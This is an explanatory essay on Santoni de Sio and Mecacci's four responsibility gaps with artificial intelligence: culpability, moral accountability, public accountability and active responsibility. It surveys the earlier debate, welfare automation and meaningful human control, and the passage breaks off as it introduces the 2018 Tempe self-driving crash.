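# Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence

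## The debate about responsibility for machines before 2021

A responsibility gap is a situation in which responsibility seems called for but no person can properly bear or discharge it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, applying it to machines that learn from experience and so behave in ways their makers cannot predict. Philosophers then used it in arguments about autonomous weapons, and later about artificial intelligence in general. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the gap is at least four connected problems: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They were largely replying to the earlier debate, which had mostly concerned blame.

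### What "responsible" means

In a 1967 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reduced the senses of "responsible" to four, which the example of a school bus driver can illustrate. The driver is responsible for the children on board because her job carries that duty (role-responsibility). If the bus slides into a wall, her speed or ice on the road may have been responsible for the crash (causal responsibility). A doctor who finds no sign of mental illness will say she was responsible for her actions, since she could understand and control them (capacity-responsibility). If she was driving too fast, a court may hold her responsible for the damage (legal liability-responsibility), and the parents may blame her whatever the court decides (moral liability-responsibility).

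Hart's example was a drunken sea captain who loses his ship and blames the winter storms. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, points out that a storm can be responsible in the causal sense just as a person can. A machine can likewise be responsible for a death, as ice can be for a skid. The dispute is over moral liability, meaning who, if anyone, deserves the blame. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thought that Hart had cleared up much confusion but had given too much weight to blame and too little to a person's basic ability to explain herself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci drew on Gardner when they revised Hart's list.

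Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "culpability" to mean blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and they give its traditional conditions as intention, foreseeability and control. When a driver crashes, these conditions concern whether she meant to crash, whether, if not, she could reasonably have foreseen that she might, and whether she could have avoided it. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces through Hart back to Aristotle the idea that people answer for their conduct because they can understand the considerations that bear on it and can direct their own behaviour. An excuse works by removing one of the conditions for culpability. For example, a driver has an excuse if she crashes on ice that no driver could have expected, but not if that morning's forecast had announced it.

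### Matthias's argument

With ordinary machines, Matthias thought, these conditions are easy to apply. The operating manual sets out what a device will do in normal use, and in that way it passes control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down the house with a candle answers for the fire herself, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer answers. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

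1. People can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates, in response to what it meets.
3. So its manufacturer, programmer and operator cannot predict or control its particular actions well enough.
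4. Therefore, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody can justly bear the responsibility.

Matthias spends most of the paper defending the third step, by tracing how programmers lose control from one technique to the next. An expert system stores its knowledge as explicit rules, which a programmer can read and correct. A neural network stores it as numerical weights, and people can find out what the network has learned only by testing it. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, programmers lose still more control, because the system keeps learning, and therefore making errors, after its makers have put it to work. Matthias's example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Even if the manufacturer can prove that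 waiting times will converge to an optimum, it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

A critic could object that although the manufacturer in this example cannot foresee the stranded executive, it can foresee that somebody will be stranded at some point. Matthias dismisses this objection in a footnote, arguing that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle responsibility. He is not obviously right, since people often blame someone for taking a risk without expecting her to know when and where the harm would occur. Matthias does accept that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter.

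Matthias argues that society must either stop using learning machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci restate the choice more starkly, as one between giving up learning machines and giving up holding people responsible for what the machines do. Matthias, however, calls the first option unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs and most citizens would not accept leaving them undone.

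### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed a column of soldiers who had laid down their weapons and were trying to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft knows the situation and makes no targeting error. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but none that could justify it.

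Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have disclosed that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer took on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns and chooses for itself will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor controlled, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The case for holding the commanding officer responsible is stronger, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell does not select its target. The more the weapon chooses for itself, Sparrow argues, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the choice. To hold the machine responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that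 others would find morally compelling. A machine with that capacity would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to be responsible themselves. He also holds that a just war requires that someone can be held to account for each killing, partly out of respect for the enemy and partly because prosecuting war crimes would otherwise be impossible. He concludes that armies should not deploy a weapon if nobody can be held to account for the killings it carries out. Requiring a human to approve each strike would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expects this to last only for the short to medium term, because the pace of combat and weak communication links will push armies to remove the human.

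Sparrow's argument differs from Matthias's, though later writers usually put the two together. Matthias relies on unpredictability, which Sparrow explicitly says is not enough, since it would leave the weapon on a par with artillery. Sparrow's argument depends on the machine acting on reasons of its own, which makes it harder to apply to a lift or a diagnostic program. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens accepted his premise that someone must be responsible and proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept responsibility in advance by signing a "blank check". This would give the victims someone to address, but it is more doubtful that consent can make a person blameworthy for a decision she did not control.

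### The problem of many hands

Matthias and Sparrow both attribute the problem to the machine. Students of government had already found a similar problem that didn't involve machines. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, later developed the idea, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take it from both Thompson and Bovens.

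A standard case of a responsibility gap is the sinking of a ferry in the English Channel in March 1987, which Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy in its checks and management, but the courts could not identify individuals seriously enough at fault to carry a penalty that matched the disaster. Da Silva adds that gaps can also arise in small groups. On a committee of three, a majority can approve each of the three conditions for a pay cut even though every member rejects one of them and therefore opposes the cut, so the cut passes while each member can point to a vote against it.

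Thompson himself is less pessimistic than this might suggest. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) argues that investigators can identify far more responsible individuals than they usually do if they reject some familiar excuses. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which would excuse every member of the organisation if it excused one. Another is ignorance of the particular failure. Thompson thinks it is enough that an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, which is close to the statistical foresight that Matthias set aside. He concedes that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can still exceed the sum of the individuals' wrongdoing. He therefore proposes appointing people to oversee and correct the organisation's structure, so that they can be blamed if it fails again.

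Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that bureaucracies and corporations can produce gaps in culpability without AI, which counts against the claim that learning machines created the gap. In their view, AI produces new versions of this old problem. They think it also adds technical opacity, which makes it harder for any one person to meet the conditions for blame.

### Simpson and Müller's bridge

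Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend a version of the view that blameless harm may be nothing to worry about, since it is nothing new. They begin by rejecting Sparrow's analogy. They argue that commanders who arm children are plainly responsible for the killings that follow, because handing a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it is negligent. Commanders who deploy nearly autonomous robots would be responsible for the same reason.

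Simpson and Müller do accept a different gap, in blameworthiness, and explain it with the example of a bridge. Engineers design a bridge to a "tolerance level", which is how reliable it ought to be given its cost, its value and the people its failure would endanger. If a 7-ton truck crosses a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons and the bridge falls, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, and building for that flood would have taken money better spent elsewhere, the deaths are nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller hold that robots can also fail without anyone being to blame.

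Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the risk. To show why a lower death toll is not enough to decide this, they compare policies for a population of 20 million. The first two policies, E and F, come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
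| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were, and nobody could justify that to them. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. H would be fairer still. War with robots can achieve G but not H, because the side that fields them takes its own soldiers out of danger while the other side's civilians remain exposed. Simpson and Müller compare a civilian's risk of unjust death from an all-human army (r1) with the same risk from an army with robots (r2). They set two conditions: r2 must be lower than r1 and as low as is technologically feasible. If an army meets both, its use of robots may be just even if some civilians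 die without anyone being to blame. They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban," but add that other objections could still count against the weapons.

### The reply of 2021

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede a good part of this. They agree that society should not pursue culpability at any cost, and that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. But they deny that the bridge example shows which gaps these are. Blame for a fallen bridge is easy to allocate because there are settled standards of reasonable care for bridges. Whether anyone can set such standards for AI is the point in dispute, so assuming them is "close to question-begging". They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who warned that the law's usual assumptions about knowledge and foreseeability may fail when a system's behaviour is emergent. They also note that designers may be unable to know that a system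 treats people unfairly, in which case they cannot promise in advance that it will meet a condition of fairness.

Simpson and Müller have a partial answer to this. Besides the bridge, they discuss Mefloquine, an anti-malarial drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Regulators license the drug based on results across a large population, since a single bad reaction doesn't show whether it is reliable enough. They could license AI the same way. But a drug stays the same after its trial, while Matthias's lifts keep changing, so a test of last year's system may be weak evidence about this year's.

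The bridge example is reassuring only to those who already think that a robot's mistake is more like a flood than like the ferry case. Da Silva holds that a gap exists only where people have a robust intuition that someone should answer for the harm, which rules out a natural disaster that everyone took reasonable precautions against. A 300-year flood seems to be such a disaster, so it would not leave a gap.

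In the second part of their reply, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a threshold "as low as technologically feasible" encourages the belief that safety is a question for engineers, who may sincerely think they did all anyone could expect while the public reasonably disagrees. They point to medical negligence, where courts have been moving away from relying exclusively on the profession's own opinion of acceptable practice. The warning is sound, but it is somewhat unfair as a criticism of Simpson and Müller, who call the tolerance level "a normative concept" and make public authorities responsible for regulating to it. Only their second condition, on feasibility, depends on what engineers report.

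### Fatalism and deflationism

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the two sides fatalists and deflationists. Fatalism is the view that the responsibility gap is new and intractable, and their examples of fatalists are Matthias and Sparrow. Deflationism is the view that the gap is neither new nor a problem. Their examples are a simple utilitarian position, on which fewer deaths are worth some loss of responsibility, and the more careful position of Simpson and Müller. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who study one part of the problem don't necessarily make these errors.

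The label "fatalist" fits neither Matthias nor Sparrow well. Matthias thought the gap was new and beyond the reach of traditional concepts, but his paper ends by asking for a way to address it "in moral practice and legislation". Sparrow comes closer, since he finds no fair bearer of responsibility for a truly autonomous weapon, but his way out is not to deploy it. In his later *Robots and respect*, he provisionally concluded that the criticisms he had considered so far did not rule out ethical uses of such weapons in some constrained roles, then looked for deeper grounds for the intuition against them. "Deflationist" suits Simpson and Müller better, though they were not complacent, since they think blameless deaths are tolerable only under two demanding conditions.

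Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's labels reflect their complaint that both sides considered only culpability. This is largely true of the two sides' conclusions, but less true of their papers as a whole. Matthias's opening definition of responsibility includes being able to explain one's intentions when asked. Sparrow says that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons, and Simpson and Müller give engineers, commanders and regulators duties to carry out before anything goes wrong. None of them treated these as separate kinds of responsibility that could fail in different ways.

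## The four gaps as set out in 2021

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four forms of responsibility that they consider especially relevant to automation and AI. Their list revises Hart's and leaves out causal responsibility.

### Culpability

After a serious accident, victims usually want to know whether someone acted wrongly and, if so, whether that person had a justification or an excuse. A culpability gap arises when people have acted wrongly but each has a legitimate excuse.

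Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car with an automated driving system and a driver on board. One company built the car, a second supplied its digital systems and a third may have developed the machine learning, which draws on data from other people's driving. Public agencies set the technical standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The car may also change how it drives as new data come in, and even its designers may not be able to understand how it reaches its decisions. If the car crashes, the driver might truthfully say that nothing warned her, and the carmaker might say just as truthfully that it had tested the software as delivered. The software firm might say that it could not have foreseen what the car would learn on the road, and the agencies might say that the car met every standard they knew how to set.

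They call such a crash avoidable, which sounds odd if everyone has an excuse. They seem to mean that no individual could have predicted or prevented it, although the people involved might have done so together. This makes the case closer to the ferry disaster than to Simpson and Müller's flood, in which the engineers did nothing wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if people can often escape blame legitimately, they will have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation. People may also have no fitting target for their anger and come to doubt that anyone can understand or correct wrongdoing. Or they may look for a scapegoat, as the philosopher John Danaher warned.

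Compensation is the easiest of these to replace, since an insurer can pay a victim without blaming anyone. The threat of blame can't stop a carmaker from causing a crash it could not have foreseen, but it can push the company to find out how its cars behave after an update. The argument about incentives is therefore strongest where people could have known more than they did, which is also where their excuses are weakest. Some later critics deny that there is a culpability gap at all.

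### Moral accountability

Moral accountability is the duty, in some circumstances, to explain one's reasons and actions when others ask about them. Most questions people ask about each other's conduct carry no threat of blame. A friend may ask someone why she was late, took up the guitar or turned down a job, simply to understand her better.

The idea comes largely from Gardner, who called the ability to explain oneself "basic responsibility". Gardner (2004), in *The Mark of Responsibility*, observes that people want their wrongs to have been justified or, failing that, excused. One obvious explanation is that they hope to escape the consequences. Another, which Gardner calls the "Aristotelian story", is that they care about making sense of what they did as something they had reasons to do. This second explanation is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci regard accountability as something to want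 and culpability as something to avoid.

Gardner was describing an ability to give an explanation, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define a duty to give one. The moral accountability gap arises when someone still has that duty but has lost the ability to fulfil it.

Their main example is a doctor who uses a deep learning system for diagnosis. The system learns from cases that specialists have already diagnosed, and the doctor then applies it to new patients. She cannot tell how it separates the sick from the healthy, and to a large extent neither can its designers. If a patient asks why she thinks he is ill, she may be able to tell him little more than the result. Companies can make this worse by keeping their systems secret to prevent industrial espionage and to tie customers to their support services, so the doctor may not understand a system even when its makers do.

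The doctor can still tell the patient why she ordered the test, how often the system has been right and why she decided to rely on it. Doctors have long given similar explanations for drugs whose workings nobody fully understood. But she cannot give the grounds for thinking that this particular patient is ill, which he asked for and would need to challenge the diagnosis. So the gap is real but narrower than the example first suggests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say only that AI may weaken, and sometimes destroy, people's ability to make sense of such a system.

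They also describe how engineers and others who develop a technology often find it hard to discuss its purpose with one another systematically. This form of the gap has little to do with opaque algorithms, since an engineer may understand every line of her code and still be unable to tell a colleague why the company is building the product. She may have no incentive or opportunity at work to raise the matter, and a more transparent algorithm would not give her either.

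When people stop exchanging reasons, they lose some trust in one another and some understanding of why things happened. They also lose a check on their own behaviour, because people who expect to be questioned about a decision tend to think harder about its effects on others.

### Public accountability

Politicians, civil servants and others with a public function owe a stricter kind of explanation. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

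Bovens includes consequences in his definition because without them the actor would merely be supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because in many countries an ombudsman cannot punish but can still be very effective in obtaining redress. He also thinks transparency is not enough, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. An agency could publish all its source code and still not be accountable under this definition.

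Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the main threat comes from a change in who makes the decisions, which began before machine learning was common. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large agencies in which "street-level" officials, who dealt with individual citizens and had wide discretion over their cases, were disappearing. System analysts and software designers had become the key actors.

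Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe how computers took over decisions from Dutch officials over several decades. At first officials used computers only to print their decisions. Later they typed forms into systems that produced decisions for them to check, and eventually the computers decided most cases alone. By 2014 computers were making 77% of decisions on child benefit, and they decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. When programmers turn legislation into software, they now exercise much of the discretion that caseworkers once had. Data analysts have also gained discretion, for example in choosing which patterns may point to fraud.

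Citizens gained something from this automation. Dutch officials once gave women students smaller grants because they assumed women could sew their own clothes. A program that applies one rule to everyone leaves no room for an individual official's prejudices. Zouridis and colleagues think automation has made these agencies more equitable and efficient in many respects. They also point out that ministers and senior managers keep their formal authority over what the programmers propose. A parliament can therefore still summon a minister, but the minister may be unable to explain how the system reached its decisions.

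Following the legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this to three kinds of "black box":

- A technical black box is a system whose workings people cannot follow.
- An organisational black box arises when the relevant work is out of sight or spread across many organisations.
- A legal black box arises when the law allows a company to keep its system secret.

Dutch child benefit shows how an organisational black box can form. A municipality registers a birth, the Social Insurance Bank uses the record to pay the benefit, and another agency's computers then use the bank's decision to prepare an application for a means-tested supplement. A parent who finds a mistake may not know which office made it. According to Zouridis and colleagues, it can be impossible to delete a decision from the system even after an official has withdrawn it, so staff can only add a note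 that the entry is inaccurate.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite *Automating Inequality* (2018) on the effects of outsourcing. In it, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes private contractors who could not or would not disclose why their welfare systems had failed. One of the book's three case studies is Indiana's attempt to automate decisions on welfare eligibility (NPR, 2018). IBM ran the system. The Nation described applicants who used up their phone minutes on hold, missed the callback and lost their claims for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". The number of denied applications doubled to more than a million in three years, according to Russell-Prywata (2018), in *Book review*.

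Eubanks (2013), in *caseworkers vs computers*, mentions an eighty-year-old woman who lost her health cover because she failed to call a hotline while she was in hospital with heart failure. The call centre staff who handled claims worked for a private contractor, but when an applicant appealed, the state had to hold the hearing and pay for it, and the contractor did not have to defend the result. Another claimant, Omega Young, lost her benefits and could no longer afford her medication. She died on 1 March 2009, and Eubanks told NPR that Young won her appeal the next day.

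The Indiana cases support the point about outsourcing better than they support any point about AI. Much of the harm came from missed telephone calls, and people could see what had gone wrong without understanding a neural network. A forum also existed, and it decided in Young's favour, though too late to help her. Bovens's definition sets no time limit, but a late explanation may be of very little use to someone who needs medicine.

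Following Bovens, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give two reasons why public accountability matters. It allows citizens to control those who govern them and to limit abuses of power. It also makes institutions more effective, because officials can learn from their failures when they have to examine them in front of others.

### Active responsibility

Culpability and both kinds of accountability are forms of passive responsibility, which concerns what has already happened. Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote shared goals and values and to prevent harm. A typical example is a company's legal duty to meet high safety standards. As far as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci knew, nobody had yet described a gap in this form of responsibility for AI.

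They think engineers are especially prone to it, and draw on Udo Pesch's work to explain why. Engineers work between science, the market and the state, so they may be unsure whether to act as scientists, technicians or business people. They could aim for truth, innovation or market share, and the profession may not have clear rules for choosing between these aims. Pesch's explanation is partly historical. Philosophers and statesmen have argued for centuries about what states, markets and science are for, but have never given technology the same attention.

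The gap takes two forms, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci base on a classification in van de Poel and Sand's *Varieties of responsibility* (2018), a paper about the extra duties that innovators may owe to society and to users. In one form, people do not recognise an obligation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that it is not her job to limit their effects on people's well-being, privacy or political freedom. They found a real case of this attitude in interviews with developers of Facebook and Twitter in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

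In other cases people know their obligation but lack the ability or motivation to meet it. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must use it within international law, but still use it illegally because their training was too short or they have not learned to resist pressure from their superiors. A lecture on the law, which might help the manager, would not address either problem. Van de Poel and Sand call what the soldiers lack "virtue", meaning the practical capacity and inclination to act on a norm.

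Active responsibility matters because other safeguards often come too late. Courts generally need proof of harm to hold anyone liable, so a company that takes a bad risk that happens to cause no harm will usually face no penalty. Until something goes wrong, the public depends on the company's own staff to care about the danger.

Of the four gaps, this one is the least specific to AI. The manager could be just as blind to the effects of a product without AI, and armies have always put pressure on soldiers. AI mostly adds new duties for which people's professions have not yet developed training or habits.

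### How the gaps differ and connect

| Gap | How AI contributes | Example | What people lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Many parties share a system that none of them can predict | Everyone involved in an avoidable car crash has an excuse | Incentives to take care, compensation, a fair target for blame |
| Moral accountability | Systems are opaque or secret, and chains of decisions grow longer | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient | Trust, understanding, reflection on their own conduct |
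| Public accountability | Discretion moves to programmers, data analysts and contractors | A welfare agency cannot explain why its system refused a claim | Democratic control, limits on abuse, learning from failure |
| Active responsibility | New duties appear that people do not see or cannot yet meet | A manager ignores her product's effect on privacy | Prevention of harm |

The meaning of "gap" varies across the rows of this table. In a culpability gap nobody deserves blame, so nobody fails in a duty by refusing to accept blame. The doctor and the welfare agency still owe an explanation but cannot give one. The manager also has a duty, and she could start to meet it immediately if she recognised it.

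These differences affect how people should address the gaps. Choosing someone to blame to close a culpability gap would be unjust to that person, whereas teaching a doctor more about her software or giving a soldier better training wrongs nobody. The differences also mean that a gap in active responsibility can exist without a gap in culpability. If the manager ought to have known about her duty to protect privacy, her ignorance is negligence and people can fairly blame her for it.

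One gap can still lead to another. Suppose a public hospital's managers buy a diagnostic system because it is accurate, and never ask whether the doctors can explain its results, because they don't see that as their job. This is a failure of active responsibility. A doctor then cannot tell a patient why the system found no tumour, which is a gap in moral accountability. If the system missed a tumour and the patient dies, the doctor may have a good excuse, since nobody gave her the means to know when the system was unreliable. The hospital's officials will also have trouble explaining the death to health inspectors.

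Whether this ends in a culpability gap depends on what the managers knew. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that people can be culpable for deploying a system when they are well aware that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. If the managers knew that about the diagnostic system, they are to blame even though the doctor is not. The influence can also run from accountability back to active responsibility. Bovens notes that although accountability is retrospective, officials who expect a hostile judgement often adjust their policies beforehand. Managers who never have to explain a purchase have less reason to think carefully about the next one.

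Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write of "at least four" gaps. They chose the forms of responsibility that seemed most relevant and did not derive them from a principle, so the list may be incomplete. Legal liability could be a fifth, since Hart distinguished it from moral blame and a company can owe damages without being at fault, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat it mostly as the legal side of culpability.

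They also maintain that responsibility gaps can arise with systems that do not learn, and the Dutch benefit and tax systems are good evidence for this. These systems' algorithms only perform calculations on data that citizens and other organisations supply. Zouridis and colleagues liken them to a Norwegian housing aid system that one legal scholar said nobody would want to call artificial intelligence. Yet Zouridis and colleagues found the content of the decision rules "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts, because the software was old and programmers had kept adding to it. So even explicit rules, which Matthias had contrasted with neural networks, can become unreadable.

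## Meaningful human control as the proposed remedy

Engineers and lawyers had proposed remedies for the responsibility gap before 2021. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some could be useful parts of a larger plan, but worry that such remedies encourage "solutionism", the belief that new technical or legal tools alone can solve a social and political problem.

### Explainable AI and new liability rules

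The main technical remedy is explainable AI, which in its most basic form lets a user understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is not enough, because an explanation can come too late or reach too few people. Specialists might be able to explain a car crash after months of work, even though nobody could have predicted it. Explaining the software also does not show which of the many companies and agencies involved should have acted differently.

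Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is not necessary either, because people can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system. Their examples include a commander whose weapon unlawfully kills civilians and the head of a road safety agency who allows an unpredictable car onto public roads. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over such decisions. The argument works better for culpability than for moral accountability. A doctor who knows her diagnostic system is opaque has no excuse for relying on it carelessly, but knowing this does not help her tell a patient why he seems to be ill.

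Legal remedies include no-fault schemes, which compensate victims without proof of negligence, and "electronic personhood", which would let the law hold a machine liable. Either might get money to a victim, but neither settles who acted wrongly or who owes the victim an explanation, and a company that can easily afford the damages may have little reason to change. Liability also suits large individual faults better than small shared ones. For example, it would make little sense to sue each person for their share of pollution, although others can still blame them for it.

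Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that those who make these proposals may not intend them as complete solutions. They are therefore criticizing the temptation to treat the proposals as complete more than a position that anyone defends.

### From the weapons debate to a theory of control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy, "meaningful human control", began as a principle in the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it to demand that humans, not computers, remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. States took more interest in the principle than in calls for a pre-emptive ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, say it succeeded partly because governments and the public could understand it without technical knowledge.

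The principle was also vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policymakers and designers could not derive rules from it without a theory of what it meant. They thought the principle should at least exclude control in name only. For example, an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on helps to cause an attack but may not have enough information to judge whether the attack is right.

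They based their theory on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so the process does not respond to reasons. Someone whom others have brainwashed may respond to reasons, but they are not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrived at two necessary conditions:

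- **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects.

The 2021 paper applies both conditions to the whole socio-technical system, meaning the machines and the people, organisations and rules around them. The machine therefore does not have to understand moral reasons if the people around it can respond to them. The 2021 version of tracing also requires that the person be able to fulfil her role.

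Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if the facts were different. A weapon tracks the presence of children at a target if it would register them if they were there and would not if they weren't. A system can be right in practice without tracking the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon under meaningful human control must track the facts, and its behaviour must also change when those facts change what its users have reason to do.

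The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver. She may be too drunk to control her car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink, knowing she would drive. With a machine, the earlier decision may be someone else's. A single person must also have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

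A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her bad reasons. This makes her clearly culpable, but it is an odd result for a condition about moral reasons. They acknowledge that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant and that the definition does not settle this. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that reasons can leave a choice undetermined, which makes both tracking and tracing harder to achieve.

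### Proximal and distal reasons

Engineers usually count a person as controlling a machine if her behaviour reliably causes changes in the machine's behaviour. The psychologist John Michon divided a driver's control into three levels: strategic planning, such as choosing a route; tactical manoeuvring; and operational control, such as steering and braking. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) object that the engineering standard can be too low, because someone who only chose the destination might count as controlling a car whose workings she did not understand.

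They propose a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. A proximal reason, such as the intention to brake now, is simple and usually close in time to the action. A distal reason, such as the plan to get home safely, is more complex and usually more remote. Traffic laws and a society's values are more distal still, so governments, as well as drivers, can have some control over a car. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a steering command to a vehicle on Mars would still be a proximal reason even if the vehicle responded about 14 minutes late.

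Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also had a distal reason, to arrive safely, and when he did not respond to the car's warnings, it had no way to act on that reason, for example by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane.

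Meaningful human control differs from direct operational control. A driver can have meaningful control without steering, and having her hands on the controls does not guarantee it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it drives only in a lane that excludes them.

### What the conditions should do for each gap

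Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect tracking and tracing to help with all four gaps, as follows:

| Gap | Tracking | Tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Widens the search to companies and regulators whose plans shaped the outcome | Makes blame fairer by considering what each person could know and do |
| Moral accountability | Identifies more people who may owe an explanation | Requires users, such as doctors, to understand the system and their own role |
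| Public accountability | Identifies public bodies that may owe an explanation | Requires officials, and not only contractors, to be able and willing to explain decisions |
| Active responsibility | Helps people recognise their duties and conflicts between values | Helps people gain the knowledge, opportunity and motivation to do their duties |

For culpability, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want tracing to prevent both scapegoating and impunity. Scapegoating means blaming people who had no fair chance to avoid doing wrong, such as a driver whom nobody had trained properly. Impunity means that nobody is to blame for an avoidable accident. This could happen if a company's managers had the technical ability to prevent a crash but not the motivation, while its drivers had the motivation but not the skill.

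For accountability, the tracing condition nearly restates the problem, because it requires the doctor to be able to explain her diagnosis, which she cannot do. The condition is more useful as a test for the hospital, which could train her, buy a system she can understand or decide not to use one. The Dutch benefit agencies might have to rebuild their software to meet the condition, because even IT experts could barely follow its decision rules. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call their proposal a sketch and leave the details to future work.

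### The death in Tempe

Their main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car struck her at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the one operator on board was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

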